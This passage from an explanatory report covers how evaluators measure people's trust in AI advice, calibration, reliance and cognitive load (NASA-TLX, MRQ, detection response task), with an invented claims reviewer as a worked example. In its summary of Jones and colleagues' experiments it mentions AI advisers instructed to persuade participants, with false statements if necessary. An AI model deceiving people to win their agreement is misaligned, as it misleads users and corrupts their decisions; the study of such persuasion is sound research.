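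Calibration and discrimination can change separately. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), people learned to classify images of cells with the help of an AI's probabilities. Only the group that saw the AI's original, worse-calibrated probabilities became better calibrated, and they gained little or nothing in discrimination. These participants were judging the cells rather than the AI, but calibration and discrimination are calculated the same way for both kinds of judgement.

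Simple arithmetic can remove a bias after the fact. In a task reported in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), GPT-4.1's confidence in its answers averaged 97%, but it was right only 53% of the time. Rescaling lowered the average confidence to 53%. Another common measure of discrimination is the probability that a right answer had a higher confidence than a wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. This was 0.64 before rescaling and 0.62 after. An evaluator could likewise subtract 10 points from each of the reviewer's answers, but that would not help the reviewer spot a bad recommendation.

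The reviewer could do better just by noticing when the AI disagrees with their first answer. The AI is right on 58 of the 66 claims where the two answers match (88%) and on 22 of the 34 where they differ (65%). A reviewer who used only those two percentages as their stated trust would have a Brier score of 0.148 and a gap of 7.5 points in stated trust between right and wrong advice. An evaluator should therefore record whether people rated the advice before or after forming their own answer, since only those who already have an answer can compare it with the AI's.

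A hundred claims is a small sample for these measures. The 5-point gap is estimated from only 20 wrong recommendations, and the answers vary enough that the true gap could be from about zero to 10 points. For claims in general, the bias could be from about 2 to 18 points.

A probability also leaves out part of what people mean by trust. The reviewer might believe that the AI is right on 90% of claims and still suspect that the insurer built it to reject expensive ones. For a single recommendation, this omission seems to matter little. Ventura and colleagues had 418 people in the United Kingdom rate 15 AI predictions each, using separate sliders for trust and estimated accuracy, and the two ratings correlated at 0.87. A warning about the AI's limitations also changed the ratings of individual predictions, but it did not change questionnaire scores after the researchers adjusted for people's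 general tendency to trust.

Some studies ask users for a yes or no instead. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), users judged whether each AI answer was correct. Users who saw the model's reasoning accepted 75% of its right answers, but seeing the reasoning also made them more willing to accept wrong ones. Evaluators can still measure discrimination from yes-or-no answers, but they can't distinguish a user who is 55% sure from one who is certain.

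Formal tests of calibration are still uncommon. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) examined a small sample of six studies of AI advice in risky settings. None had used a formal test of calibration, and several had not measured behaviour either.

### Checking whether trust follows accuracy

A weaker method is to check whether trust rises and falls with the AI's accuracy. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes earlier research in which people's trust tended to grow over a series of cases if the AI was at least 70% accurate, and to shrink if it was less accurate. This method works with any trust questionnaire, because trust and accuracy don't have to be measured in the same unit.

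The correlation between trust and accuracy cannot show whether trust is at the right level, or whether it changes enough as accuracy changes. Suppose the AI's accuracy rises from 60% to 70%, 80% and 90% over four months, and the reviewer's trust score rises from 6.1 to 6.2, 6.3 and 6.4. The correlation is 1, even though the reviewer trusted the AI almost as much when it got four claims in ten wrong as when it got one in ten wrong.

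The correlation also depends on how much the AI's accuracy varies. If accuracy varies only between 78% and 82%, even an attentive reviewer would need to see many hundreds of claims to notice the difference, so a correlation near zero would not be the reviewer's fault.

### Whether trust predicts reliance

Evaluators often use trust scores to predict what people will do. The best summary of how well this works is Patton and Wickens's review, *The relationship of trust and dependence* (2024), which uses "dependence" for what this report calls reliance. They found a low average correlation between trust and reliance across people, so those who trust automation more do not necessarily rely on it more.

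An earlier version of the review, *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023), collected 25 correlations between trust ratings and behaviour. They averaged 0.15, so trust accounted for about 2% of the variation in reliance. The correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.71, but the highest came from only six people. All the studies date from 2022 or earlier, so they are about alarms, decision aids and control systems rather than today's chatbots.

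Imprecise measurement may partly explain the low average correlation. Random error in either measure reduces the observed correlation to roughly the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If the trust scale had a reliability of 0.9 and the measure of reliance only 0.5, a true correlation of 0.22 would appear as 0.15. The true link could therefore be somewhat stronger than the average suggests, but it is unlikely to be strong.

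Patton and Wickens also looked at experiments that varied the automation's accuracy. Higher accuracy raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised reliance, though the exact ratio depends on how one converts ratings and behaviour to a common scale. If the insurer's reviewers rate an upgraded model much higher on trust, they may still follow its advice only slightly more often than before.

Trust may better predict how much people check the automation. In Patton's earlier version, people with higher trust spent less time looking at the automation or its data. The average correlation was −0.31, but it comes from only two studies with 41 people in total.

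Professionals do not necessarily act on their trust more than other people do. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) had 17 US Army aviators perform four simulated tasks at once, any of which they could hand over to automation. The aviators rated their trust on the Jian scale after each of four trials. Their trust did not predict how much they used the automation, and neither did its accuracy, which was 70% in some trials and 90% in others.

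Reliance depended heavily on the kind of task. Aviators chose to hand over resource management in 59 of 68 cases but system monitoring in only 24 of 68. They were also more likely to accept a prompt to switch the automation on when they rated their workload as high. With 17 people, the study could easily have missed a modest effect of trust, but it shows that the situation can strongly affect reliance.

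### Advisers with good and bad records

Jones and colleagues tested directly whether people learn how far to rely on a conversational AI. Their four experiments shared the same plan. In the third, participants first answered 30 two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability, and stated their confidence in each answer. The adviser then built a track record over four conversations by arguing for the right answer in all, half or none of them. To test its influence, the researchers counted how often participants gave way in a fifth conversation.

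| Experiment and adviser | Told the right answer each time? | Adviser 100% accurate before | 50% accurate | 0% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: AI, participant unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: AI, participant unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: AI, participant sure and right | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3: AI, participant sure and right | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| 3: One-line hint, participant sure and right | Yes | 25% | not tested | 6% |
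| 3: One-line hint, participant sure and right | No | 19% | not tested | 16% |
| 4: AI, participant sure | Yes | 90% | 55% | not tested |
| 4: Another person, participant sure | Yes | 51% | 45% | not tested |

When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, they followed an AI with a good record much more than one with a bad record. Without this feedback, the AI's record had no detectable effect on how much they followed it in the fifth conversation. The first two experiments ran at different times, so their participants might have differed, but the pattern was the same in the third, where feedback was assigned at random.

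Opinion and behaviour differed most strikingly in the first experiment. Participants whose adviser had been wrong in all four earlier conversations still followed its advice in 61% of the final conversations. When asked afterwards how likely they would be to follow its advice in a real situation, they gave it 2.5 out of 7.

This is less paradoxical than it looks. Participants felt very unsure about the last question, with an average confidence of 21%, and Jones and colleagues calculated that people this unsure would change their answer about 40% of the time by chance. The 61% also comes from 36 people, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 45% to 75%. Participants gave the rating after the final conversation, about a hypothetical situation in which a mistake might leave them worse off, whereas in the experiment they earned nothing for right answers.

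Even so, most people who had seen the adviser fail all four times did not keep their own answer, although they had good reason to.

People's opinions were often more sensitive to the adviser's quality than their behaviour was. In the second experiment, participants without feedback deferred to all three advisers equally often, but they estimated that the accurate one had made fewer errors (3.0 on a seven-point scale, versus 4.0 for each of the others). In the fourth, participants noticed which human advisers had been wrong more often but did not rely on them significantly less. Measuring only reliance would not have shown that participants noticed these differences.

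Participants could also reject a bad argument without becoming suspicious of the AI. In the early conversations of the third experiment, the AI persuaded participants who received no feedback 81% of the time when it argued for a right answer and 48% of the time when it argued for a wrong one. By the fifth conversation, those who had heard only arguments for wrong answers were no harder to persuade than the rest. Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt confident enough to keep their own answer, but not to conclude that the AI was unreliable.

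Reliance on the AI was high from the start. In the first conversation of the fourth experiment, before the AI had any record, it persuaded 83% of the people it disagreed with, while human advisers persuaded 50%. A good record could hardly raise the AI's rate, but evidence of errors could lower it. In the first experiment, the always-wrong adviser's success rate fell from 56% to 35% over the first four conversations.

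The results without feedback may be too pessimistic about ordinary work. In earlier research with human advisers, people learned who gave good advice without being told the right answers, partly by noticing who agreed with them when they felt sure. Participants in the study by Jones and colleagues could not learn this way, because they were wrong on half of the early questions and each adviser agreed with them exactly half the time. The invented reviewer is right on 70% of claims, so an AI that often agrees with the reviewer is probably more accurate than one that rarely does. But the reviewer would also come to trust an AI that made the same mistakes.

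The advisers in these experiments were instructed to persuade, with false statements if necessary, and each participant had only five short conversations. If people used an AI for months and its mistakes were unintentional, they might find it easier to learn how accurate it is, or they might stop paying attention to it.

### Studies that find a stronger link

Two recent studies seem to contradict the low correlation in Patton and Wickens's review. One, *Show me the evidence*, found a correlation of 0.425 between trust and following the AI's recommendation. Participants judged eight factual claims, choosing for each whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research, and reported their trust at the end.

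The study's positive correlation for all participants together conflicts with the negative correlations within its three groups (−0.35, −0.17 and −0.35). The groups, which saw different kinds of explanation, used the AI's verdict at similar rates (52%, 58% and 54%), and the type of explanation had no detectable effect on trust. When groups have nearly the same averages, the overall correlation must be close to the correlations within the groups, so at least one of the reported figures must be wrong. A coding error is one possible cause. Until the researchers resolve the discrepancy, the study is weak evidence for a link in either direction.

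The stronger of the two studies is *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026). Members of the public answered science questions and doctors diagnosed patients from descriptions, with 30 problems each. The study used the judge-advisor design, with a simulated AI that also stated its confidence. After each problem, participants learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. The researchers used each rating to predict whether the person would switch to the AI's answer the next time the two disagreed. Trust and switching correlated at 0.80 to 0.95, depending on the task and the AI.

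These correlations are not comparable with Patton's 0.15. Srinivasan and Thomason grouped all the decisions by trust rating, calculated the share of switches for each rating and correlated the ratings with those shares. Averaging removes most of the variation between individual decisions. Suppose people switch 40% of the time when their trust is 0, 42% when it is 1, and so on up to 60% when it is 10. The grouped correlation is 1, but if all ratings are equally common, the correlation between trust and individual decisions is only about 0.13.

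The actual differences in behaviour were larger than in this example. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its right diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise. Trust clearly had some relation to what the doctors did next, even if the correlations exaggerate how well it predicts a single decision.

### What could explain the different results

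Patton's correlations compare different people, and a link that holds for each person can disappear or reverse in such a comparison. For example, one reviewer's trust might be 4 in a bad week and 6 in a good one, and they might accept 60% and 70% of the advice that contradicts their first answer. A more experienced colleague's trust might be 6 and 8 in the same weeks, with only 40% and 50% of such advice accepted. Both rely on the AI more when they trust it more, but the colleague trusts it more than the reviewer does and relies on it less.

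An evaluator can isolate changes within a person by subtracting the person's average trust from each of their ratings before relating the ratings to behaviour. Srinivasan and Thomason pooled all their participants, so their results mix changes within a person with differences between people. They acknowledge that users with generally low trust supply more of the low-trust decisions. Their results are consistent with a strong link between trust and behaviour within each person but do not establish one.

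The timing of the trust rating also matters. Srinivasan and Thomason measured trust just before the decision they wanted to predict, while Jones and colleagues and *Show me the evidence* measured it after all the decisions. A later rating may partly result from the behaviour, because someone who followed the AI and did well has a reason to trust it. Patton cites an old suggestion that people also come to trust what they depend on because they want to trust it.

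Participants in *Adjust for Trust* also learned the right answer after every problem, so their trust and their reliance could both respond to the same recent successes and failures. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, when participants got no such feedback, their reliance did not respond to the adviser's record. Ventura and colleagues' participants never learned which predictions were right, and the study found no evidence that their calibration improved over 15 cases, although the statistical models for testing this failed to fit. An insurer may not learn whether a claim was valid until months later, if at all, so its reviewers' situation is closer to the experiments without feedback.

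Trust and reliance can change by different amounts even when people get feedback. Fike and colleagues describe an experiment in which people's trust fell after the AI made errors, but their reliance fell less. People may also rely on AI because they have no good alternative. A student in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* called AI the only option when stuck at two in the morning.

Self-confidence is probably the most important factor that a trust questionnaire leaves out. In three experiments where people could choose whether to use automation, Patton found that their use of it was related to the difference between their trust in it and their confidence in themselves. In all four of Jones and colleagues' experiments, people who were surer of their first answer were harder to persuade.

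Probabilities make it possible to work out how much self-confidence should matter. Suppose that two reviewers both believe that the AI is right 80% of the time. On a particular claim, one is 60% sure of their own first answer and the other is 95% sure, and the AI disagrees with both. A claim is either valid or invalid, so exactly one side is right. If the AI's errors are independent of the reviewer's, the chance that the AI is right is

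(0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 73%

for the first reviewer and

(0.8 × 0.05) / (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.95) = 17%

for the second. The first reviewer should switch to the AI's answer and the second should not, although they trust the AI equally.

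## Rating scales for cognitive load

An AI adviser that makes a reviewer's work easier may be worth having even if it does not make the reviewer more accurate. Evaluators usually measure this by asking people to rate the load of a task, and most use the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). Hart and Staveland presented it in 1988 in *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*, after three years of research with laboratory tasks and flight simulators.

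### The six items and their weights

People rate six aspects of a task, usually right after doing it. They mark each on a line from low to high, which the researcher converts to a number from 0 to 100. The line for performance runs from good (0) to poor (100) instead. Suppose the invented reviewer fills in the scale after a batch of claims without the AI adviser:

| Item | What the person rates | Rating (invented) | Weight (invented) | Rating × weight |
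|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | How much thinking, deciding, remembering and searching the task took | 70 | 5 | 350 |
| Physical demand | How much physical activity it took | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Temporal demand | How much time pressure they felt | 60 | 3 | 180 |
| Performance | How successful they think they were | 30 | 2 | 60 |
| Effort | How hard they had to work to perform at that level | 65 | 4 | 260 |
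| Frustration | How insecure, discouraged, irritated, stressed and annoyed they felt | 35 | 1 | 35 |
| Total | | 270 | 15 | 885 |

Raw TLX is the average of the six ratings, 270 / 6 = 45. In the original version, the person also compares all 15 pairs of items and picks the one in each pair that contributed more to the task's load. An item's weight is the number of times the person picked it. The weighted score is the sum of each rating times its weight, divided by 15, which gives 885 / 15 = 59.

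Hart and Staveland added weights because people mean different things by workload, such as time pressure or effort. At first they asked people which factors mattered to them in general. Those weights reduced the disagreement between raters but barely made the score more sensitive to changes in the task, so in the final version people compare the items for the specific task they did.

The six items came from a longer list that Hart and Staveland tested in 16 experiments. They dropped fatigue because it had little to do with people's ratings of overall workload, and stress because it overlapped heavily with frustration. The resulting scale measures more than mental effort. If an adviser's irritating interface raised the reviewer's frustration from 35 to 65, Raw TLX would rise from 45 to 50 without the reviewer thinking any harder.

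In the validation study, six men did 13 tasks. Their ratings on the six items accounted for 78% to 90% of the variation in a single rating of overall workload, depending on the type of task. In another study, ratings four weeks apart correlated at 0.83. These are good results, but the first shows only that people's answers to similar questions agree. The HRI Scale Database's *NASA Task Load Index (TLX)* page scores the scale's development five out of 13, one point lower than the Jian trust scale, partly because no test of the factor structure was found.

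### Why most researchers drop the weights

NASA still describes the overall score as a weighted average, but most researchers skip the 15 comparisons, partly to save time. Pahr and Di Bartolomeo (2025), in *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies*, had people rate a chart-reading task with NASA-TLX and then rate the work of filling in NASA-TLX. The full version took a median of 156 seconds and Raw TLX took 81. Median frustration with the questionnaire was 70 for the full version and 40 for Raw TLX, though only seven people used the full version and ten used Raw TLX. The extra work matters less in a long study, because people need to give weights only once for each kind of task.

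The weights also seem to add little. Hart (2006), in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, counted 29 studies that compared the weighted version with Raw TLX. Some found Raw TLX more sensitive, some less and some equally sensitive, so Hart concluded that either version seems suitable.

*Weight watchers* (Virtanen, Mansikka and colleagues, 2021) describes faults in the weighting itself. Someone who ranks the items consistently, as the invented reviewer did, always gets the weights 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. The top item then makes up a third of the total weight and the bottom item counts for nothing, however large or small the person thinks the differences are. People cannot say that two items matter equally, and they can give three items the same weight only by contradicting themselves, for example by picking effort over frustration, frustration over time pressure, and time pressure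 over effort.

Virtanen and colleagues had 20 fighter pilots try two alternatives to the original weighting method, both from decision analysis. Seventeen of the pilots had given some item the maximum weight of 0.33 under the original method. When they could state how much more important one item was than another, 16 of the 17 gave their top item more than that, up to 0.48. When they gave each item points out of 100, the same pilots' top weights were 0.20 to 0.29. So the original method restricts people, but the results from the two alternatives conflict on whether its maximum is too low.

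The pilots averaged 43.0 with Raw TLX and 50.3 with the original weights over 715 simulated missions. The weighted score is usually higher because people tend to give more weight to whatever they rated as demanding. A raw score from one study is therefore not comparable with a weighted score from another. Pahr and Di Bartolomeo found an even larger gap, 52 against 65, among the seven people who gave weights. They argue for keeping the weights because they show what made the task demanding for each person. That is an advantage, but the higher score is not necessarily more accurate.

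Weighted and unweighted NASA-TLX scores rank tasks from easy to hard in nearly the same order, so the choice between them hardly matters for that purpose. In *Streamlining NASA Task Load Index for Simulated Fighter Missions*, Mansikka and Virtanen (2026) found that a plain average of five items, without physical demand, had a rank correlation of 0.97 with a weighted score based on all six. An insurer that compares the same kind of claims with and without an AI can safely use the unweighted version, Raw TLX. Weights make more sense for comparing different kinds of work, such as reviewing claims and taking calls from angry claimants.

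Leaving out physical demand changes the score, even for office work, where the item may seem unnecessary. The invented reviewer's average rises from 45 over six items to 52 over the remaining five.

### What a score of 45 means

Hertzum reviewed 556 papers and found an average score of 42. In another review, Grier found averages from 6 to 88.5, and even people who only waited scored 12 and 15. For clinicians in real healthcare settings, Hertzum found a mean of 49, with nurses at 63 and physicians at 40. The reviewer's 45 is therefore an ordinary score, but that doesn't make the load acceptable. Hart wrote in 2006 that researchers were still a long way from identifying a "redline" above which load is too high for any task.

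Small differences in the form can also change a score by several points. Hart and Staveland found that computer ratings averaged seven points higher than paper ratings, although the two methods put the tasks in almost the same order. Some researchers replace the line with a seven-point scale. If the invented reviewer had to choose the nearest of seven evenly spaced points for each item, their Raw TLX score would be 47 instead of 45. Taylor (2026), in *Tipping the Scales*, found that response format and rounding both significantly changed the distribution of ratings, and that the format may affect which experimental results are significant.

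Taylor also confirmed an old suspicion that the reversed performance scale confuses people. A reviewer who assumes that a high number means good performance might mark 70 instead of 30, which would raise Raw TLX from 45 to 52. An evaluator should label both ends of this scale clearly on the screen and use the same form throughout a study.

Equal differences in score may not reflect equal differences in load. Hart and Staveland conceded that the intervals between their ratings might not be equal, and Estes later found an S-shaped relationship between load and its ratings. A fall from 60 to 45 may thus be a larger or smaller change than a fall from 45 to 30, and a score of 60 does not mean twice the load of 30. In *The Mathematical Meaninglessness of the NASA Task Load Index*, Bolton, Biltekoff and Humphrey (2023) object to the index because of these limits on what arithmetic its ratings allow.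 Rank-based tests avoid part of the problem, but the overall score is still an average of ratings.

### Alternatives to NASA-TLX

The mental effort scale that Paas published in 1992 is a single question with nine answers, from "very, very low" to "very, very high". It comes from research on learning. It suits studies that need a rating after every claim or a rating that excludes frustration and time pressure, but it cannot show where the effort came from.

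The Instantaneous Self-Assessment is also a single question, with five answers, but people answer it at intervals while they work. Asking during the task helps because nobody knows exactly what a rating at the end measures, and it may reflect the hardest moment, the average or the total amount of work. If five of the 100 claims are extremely hard and the rest are easy, an average near 45 would not show the five moments when the reviewer was overloaded. However, the questions interrupt the work, a drawback that physiological measures of load avoid.

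The Multiple Resources Questionnaire (MRQ) has 17 items, each about a different mental or physical process, such as recognising written words, short-term memory or speaking. People rate how much they used each one from 0 (not at all) to 4 (extremely). It builds on a theory by Wickens that people have several separate pools of attention, so two tasks interfere most when they draw on the same pool. For example, a driver can listen to directions more easily than read them. The MRQ helps a designer decide how an assistant should present its advice, since it might show that claims reviewers are already reading as much as they can. But these reviewers would find several items irrelevant, such as those on recognising faces or identifying shapes by touch.

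### How researchers use the scales

In *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?*, Babaei, Dingler and colleagues (2025) found 311 full papers measuring mental workload that were published up to 2020 at CHI, the leading conference on human-computer interaction. Of the 270 published in the last ten years of that period, only two used anything other than NASA-TLX. They then read a random sample of 75 closely.

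The papers used 22 different terms for what NASA-TLX measures, including "difficulty" and "effort". Fourteen reported using Raw TLX and two reported using the weights, while most of the others did not specify. Fourteen changed the scale, usually the number of points, and five added items such as annoyance or fatigue. Only five mentioned whether people answered on paper or on a screen, although this can make a seven-point difference. Several papers had no research question about workload, and the scale seems to have been included out of habit.

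Twenty papers compared the items separately and calculated no overall score. Babaei and colleagues object that Hart and Staveland chose the items for their joint relation to workload, and that mental demand alone does not measure workload. But Hart considers the separate items one of the scale's strengths, since they help designers find the source of a problem. An evaluator can satisfy both views by choosing the overall score as the main result in advance and then using the items to explain it.

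The sample is too small for precise percentages and predates today's AI assistants. Still, a reader who finds "NASA-TLX = 45" in a paper often can't tell how the researchers calculated it.

### An experiment on an easy and a hard task

Babaei and colleagues also tested NASA-TLX and the MRQ in an online experiment that yielded usable data from 98 participants. Groups of letters lit up in turn, and participants typed using only the space bar, pressing it when the group with the next letter was lit. Each group stayed lit for one second in the easy version and half a second in the hard one. Each participant completed two rounds of just one version and filled in Raw TLX and the MRQ after each round.

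Before typing, participants did a memory exercise that was easy in one round and hard in the other. The researchers wanted to know whether the load of the exercise would affect the ratings of the typing.

| Result | Raw TLX (0 to 100) | MRQ (0 to 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, easy typing | 52 | 1.42 |
| Mean, hard typing | 48 | 1.56 |
| Mean after the easy memory exercise | 49.9 | 1.50 |
| Mean after the hard memory exercise | 50.6 | 1.48 |
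| Cronbach's alpha | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Correlation with typing speed | −0.23 | −0.16 |

Neither questionnaire distinguished the easy version from the hard one, and people who did the hard version gave slightly lower ratings on Raw TLX. The small sample, which Babaei and colleagues mention as a possible reason, is unlikely to be the whole explanation. If the groups were about equal in size, the true difference could be anywhere from 11 points lower for the hard version to 3 points higher, so the hard version is unlikely to have raised ratings much.

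A better objection is that nobody tried both versions, so the people who used the hard one did not know it was harder. Hart and Staveland had warned that people rate a task by comparing it with similar experiences, and that each person picks a different comparison unless the researcher supplies one. In their validation study, the same six men did all the tasks. In Rey-Becerra and colleagues' control-room study, where ratings did rise with the number of tasks, the volunteers had also tried both conditions. Babaei and colleagues accept that the scales are prone to miss differences without a reference task.

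It is also doubtful that the hard version was much harder. To show that it was, the researchers point out that participants needed 11.8 steps of the moving light per character in the hard version and 5.6 in the easy one. But each step took half as long, so people typed at almost the same speed, taking about 5.9 seconds per character in the hard version and 5.6 in the easy one. If they let the right group of letters pass and waited for it to come round again, the hard version may have felt no more demanding.

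The experiment is thus a serious warning about using NASA-TLX to compare separate groups, but only weak evidence that the scale fails when the same people rate both conditions. An insurer would be comparing separate groups if it gave the AI to half of its reviewers and asked everyone for ratings. It should instead have each reviewer work both with and without the AI, in random order. If that is impossible, all reviewers could first rate the same very easy claim and the same very hard one, so that they share an idea of what the ends of the scale mean.

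The other results are mixed. The alpha of 0.74 is acceptable. The ratings did not change with the memory exercise, but they did not respond to the typing task either, so the scale may simply be insensitive. Raw TLX scores had a correlation of −0.23 with typing speed and so accounted for about 5% of the variation in performance. Babaei and colleagues advise against using either questionnaire to predict performance.

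Raw TLX and the MRQ correlated at only 0.23. Random error does not explain the low correlation, because correcting for the two questionnaires' alphas raises it only to 0.23 / √(0.74 × 0.81) = 0.30. Kopka and colleagues took correlations of up to 0.25 as evidence that their trust scale measured something other than load. By that standard, the two load questionnaires measure largely different things.

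### Is cognitive load one thing?

Hart and Staveland call workload a "hypothetical construct", something that exists but nobody can observe directly, like intelligence. If they are right, good measures of load should rise and fall together, and a low correlation between two measures shows that at least one is poor. Alternatively, load may be an "intervening variable", a convenient name for whatever a particular scale yields. In that case, there is no reason to expect a NASA-TLX score and an MRQ score to agree.

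Babaei and colleagues think their results favour the second view, but they do not draw a firm conclusion. A correlation between two questionnaires in one typing task cannot show which view is right. The MRQ adds up the use of 17 processes, most of which typing hardly involves, so its total may be a poor measure of load even if load is real. There may also be several kinds of load, as Wickens's theory implies, with each questionnaire measuring a different mixture. Babaei and colleagues prefer a definition with several dimensions for realistic tasks.

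*Controversy in human factors constructs and the explosive use of the NASA-TLX* (2014) takes the more pragmatic position that concepts such as workload are meant to predict rather than to reflect an empirical reality. It finds no sign that researchers have gradually improved NASA-TLX, and attributes the scale's dominance to the tendency of popular things to become more popular.

On this view, a score is only as good as its predictions, and NASA-TLX predicts performance poorly, with a correlation of −0.23. Hertzum (2022), in *Associations among workload dimensions, performance, and situational characteristics*, reviewed 384 papers and found that differences in load had only a slight to fair association with error rates and completion times. People who believe that load is real can explain this by saying that workers put more effort into harder tasks and so avoid a drop in performance. Hertzum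 found evidence of this too. Someone who treats load as a mere name would need to find other outcomes that the score predicts. One candidate is the use of automation, since the aviators studied by Ranes and colleagues were more likely to accept help when they rated their workload as high.

Evaluators don't have to resolve the dispute, but they should take it into account when reporting results. They can defend "Raw TLX fell by 15 points" on either view, but "Cognitive load fell by a third" is justified only if load is one quantity and the scale measures it in equal steps.

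### What a lower score means with an AI assistant

Suppose the reviewer's ratings with the AI adviser fall to 45 for mental demand, 45 for temporal demand, 20 for performance, 40 for effort and 20 for frustration, with physical demand still at 10. Raw TLX is now 30 instead of 45. The AI may have spared the reviewer needless work, such as searching a long policy for the relevant clause, or the reviewer may have stopped checking the AI's recommendations.

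Two reviewers could both score 30 for load and correct 15 of their 22 errors when the AI is right. On the 12 claims where they were right at first and the AI was wrong, the first reviewer keeps nine right answers and the second keeps three. Their totals are 58 + 15 + 9 = 82 and 58 + 15 + 3 = 76. Both get 70 claims right alone, so the insurer would see less load and better results from each. Both would also improve greatly on an efficiency score that divides accuracy by load. Only the count of AI errors each reviewer resisted would show that the second has largely stopped checking.

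The performance item can make this worse. A reviewer who wrongly believes the AI catches every mistake will probably report having done well, which lowers the TLX score. Over-reliance can therefore lead reviewers to report a lower load than they would if they knew about the errors.

Cognitive load theory, from educational psychology, distinguishes three kinds of load. Intrinsic load comes from the complexity of the material, extraneous load from the way it is presented, and germane load from the effort of learning to understand it. An adviser helps by removing extraneous load, but removing germane load may leave a trainee unable to judge claims alone. NASA-TLX combines all three. Babaei and colleagues recommend questionnaires by Leppink and by Klepsch for studying these kinds of load, which may help with trainees. The questionnaires are less likely to reveal checks that people missed, because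 people cannot easily rate the effort of something they did not think to do.

A load rating may also reveal little about how people use AI. In Padmakumar and colleagues' study, the web developers with less time handed more of their work to the AI, yet they rated their mental demand almost the same as the others did. Perhaps the time pressure added about as much demand as the AI removed. The researchers also quizzed the developers on their own code. Wrong answers can show when someone has accepted work without understanding it, which a rating of mental demand cannot, though they are not the same as errors in the product.

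If load falls and reviewers still catch as many of the AI's errors, the reduction is probably genuine. Load is worth measuring even when accuracy stays the same because, in line with Hertzum's finding about extra effort, reviewers may previously have kept up their accuracy only by working harder. If load falls and more AI errors get through, reduced checking is the more likely explanation. Records of whether reviewers opened the claim documents before deciding would help confirm this.

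A higher score is just as ambiguous. It may mean that the AI's explanations are hard to follow, or that reviewers are checking them conscientiously. It may also come from having too little to do. Hart cites research in which people found watching for rare events extremely demanding, although the task seemed to require almost nothing of them. A reviewer who spends the day approving a very accurate AI's recommendations while watching for the occasional mistake has a similar job.

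## Secondary tasks and physiological signals

Load questionnaires depend on what people notice, remember and are willing to report. Evaluators can instead measure how well people keep up with a small extra task, or record signals from the body. Both methods can also show how load changes while people work.

### The detection response task

People have limited attention, so a second task gets only what the main task leaves over. If a reviewer responds more slowly than usual to a simple signal, the claim on the screen is probably taking up more of their attention. Responses can slow down even when the reviewer's decisions are as good as ever.

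The best-standardised secondary task is the detection response task (DRT), which researchers use to test phones and dashboard systems in cars. *Detection-Response Task* (Stojmenova and Sodnik, 2018) describes the procedure. A light, sound or vibration comes every three to five seconds, and the person presses a button attached to a finger. A press between 100 and 2,500 milliseconds after the signal counts as a hit. The two scores are the average response time and the share of signals hit. Slower responses and more misses mean a higher cognitive load.

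Suppose the invented reviewer wears a small vibrating motor for 20 minutes of work with the AI adviser and 20 minutes without it, and receives about 300 signals in each session. If the average response time is 500 milliseconds without the AI and 450 with it, and the hit rate is the same, the adviser seems to have freed some attention. The 10% drop in response time doesn't mean that load fell by 10%, because part of each response time is spent feeling the vibration and moving a finger.

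The evaluator needs both the response time and the miss rate, because the average response time leaves out the misses. In *Visual and Cognitive Demands of a Large Language Model-Powered In-vehicle Conversational Agent* (Monk, Ayala and colleagues, 2026), people responded to vibrations while driving on public roads and doing other tasks. They missed 29% of the vibrations when only following directions on a screen, 43% during a hands-free phone call, 43% to 45% when talking to Gemini Live, Google's voice assistant, and 52% when checking sums while memorising words. The response times therefore describe only the moments when drivers had enough attention left to notice the vibration.

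Monk and colleagues, two of whom work for Google, conclude that talking to the assistant is about as demanding as a phone call and that this supports its safe use. The comparison is reasonable, but the conclusion about safety depends on other research, which found no increase in crashes during hands-free calls.

Slow responses can indicate boredom or drowsiness as well as overload. *Adopting Stimulus Detection Tasks for Cognitive Workload Assessment* (Biondi, 2024) describes several studies in which drivers responded more slowly when the car was partly driving itself. Some researchers attributed this to the extra work of watching the automation, while others, including Biondi, thought the drivers had too little to do. The response times fit both explanations, and they would be just as ambiguous for a reviewer who mostly approves an AI's recommendations. Biondi advises collecting other evidence,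 such as ratings or brain activity, before choosing an explanation.

### How the extra task disturbs the work

The DRT also adds to the load it measures. Biondi, Balasingam and Ayare (*On the Cost of Detection Response Task Performance on Cognitive Load*, 2021) gave 28 volunteers memory tasks with or without it. With the DRT, volunteers had larger pupils, rated their workload higher and did worse on the memory tasks. The DRT increased pupil size about as much as moving from an easy task to the hardest memory task did. Stojmenova and Sodnik found no significant change in pupil size in a driving simulator, but the DRT made drivers' acceleration less steady and affected how long they spent on another task.

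An evaluator should therefore use the DRT both with and without the AI, and measure accuracy and speed in separate sessions without the DRT. The comparison may still not be perfectly fair, because the DRT could disturb people more in the harder condition.

The DRT also suits some tasks better than others. Schindhelm and Schmidt (2015), in *Evaluation of the TDRT*, found that the vibrating version detected differences in memory load but not in the difficulty of a task done with the eyes and hands. They recommend caution when tasks involve a lot of movement. Someone typing may press the button late just because their fingers are busy, so the DRT is better for measuring the load of reading claims than of writing letters to claimants.

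### Slower responses but unchanged ratings

*Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (White, Rose and colleagues, 2026) used the DRT to test whether AI makes code less demanding to understand. Twenty students each read six pieces of Java code of about 30 to 70 lines. They could use Google's Gemini chatbot for three of them. After each piece, they answered four questions without the AI but with the code still on the screen, then filled in the NASA-TLX.

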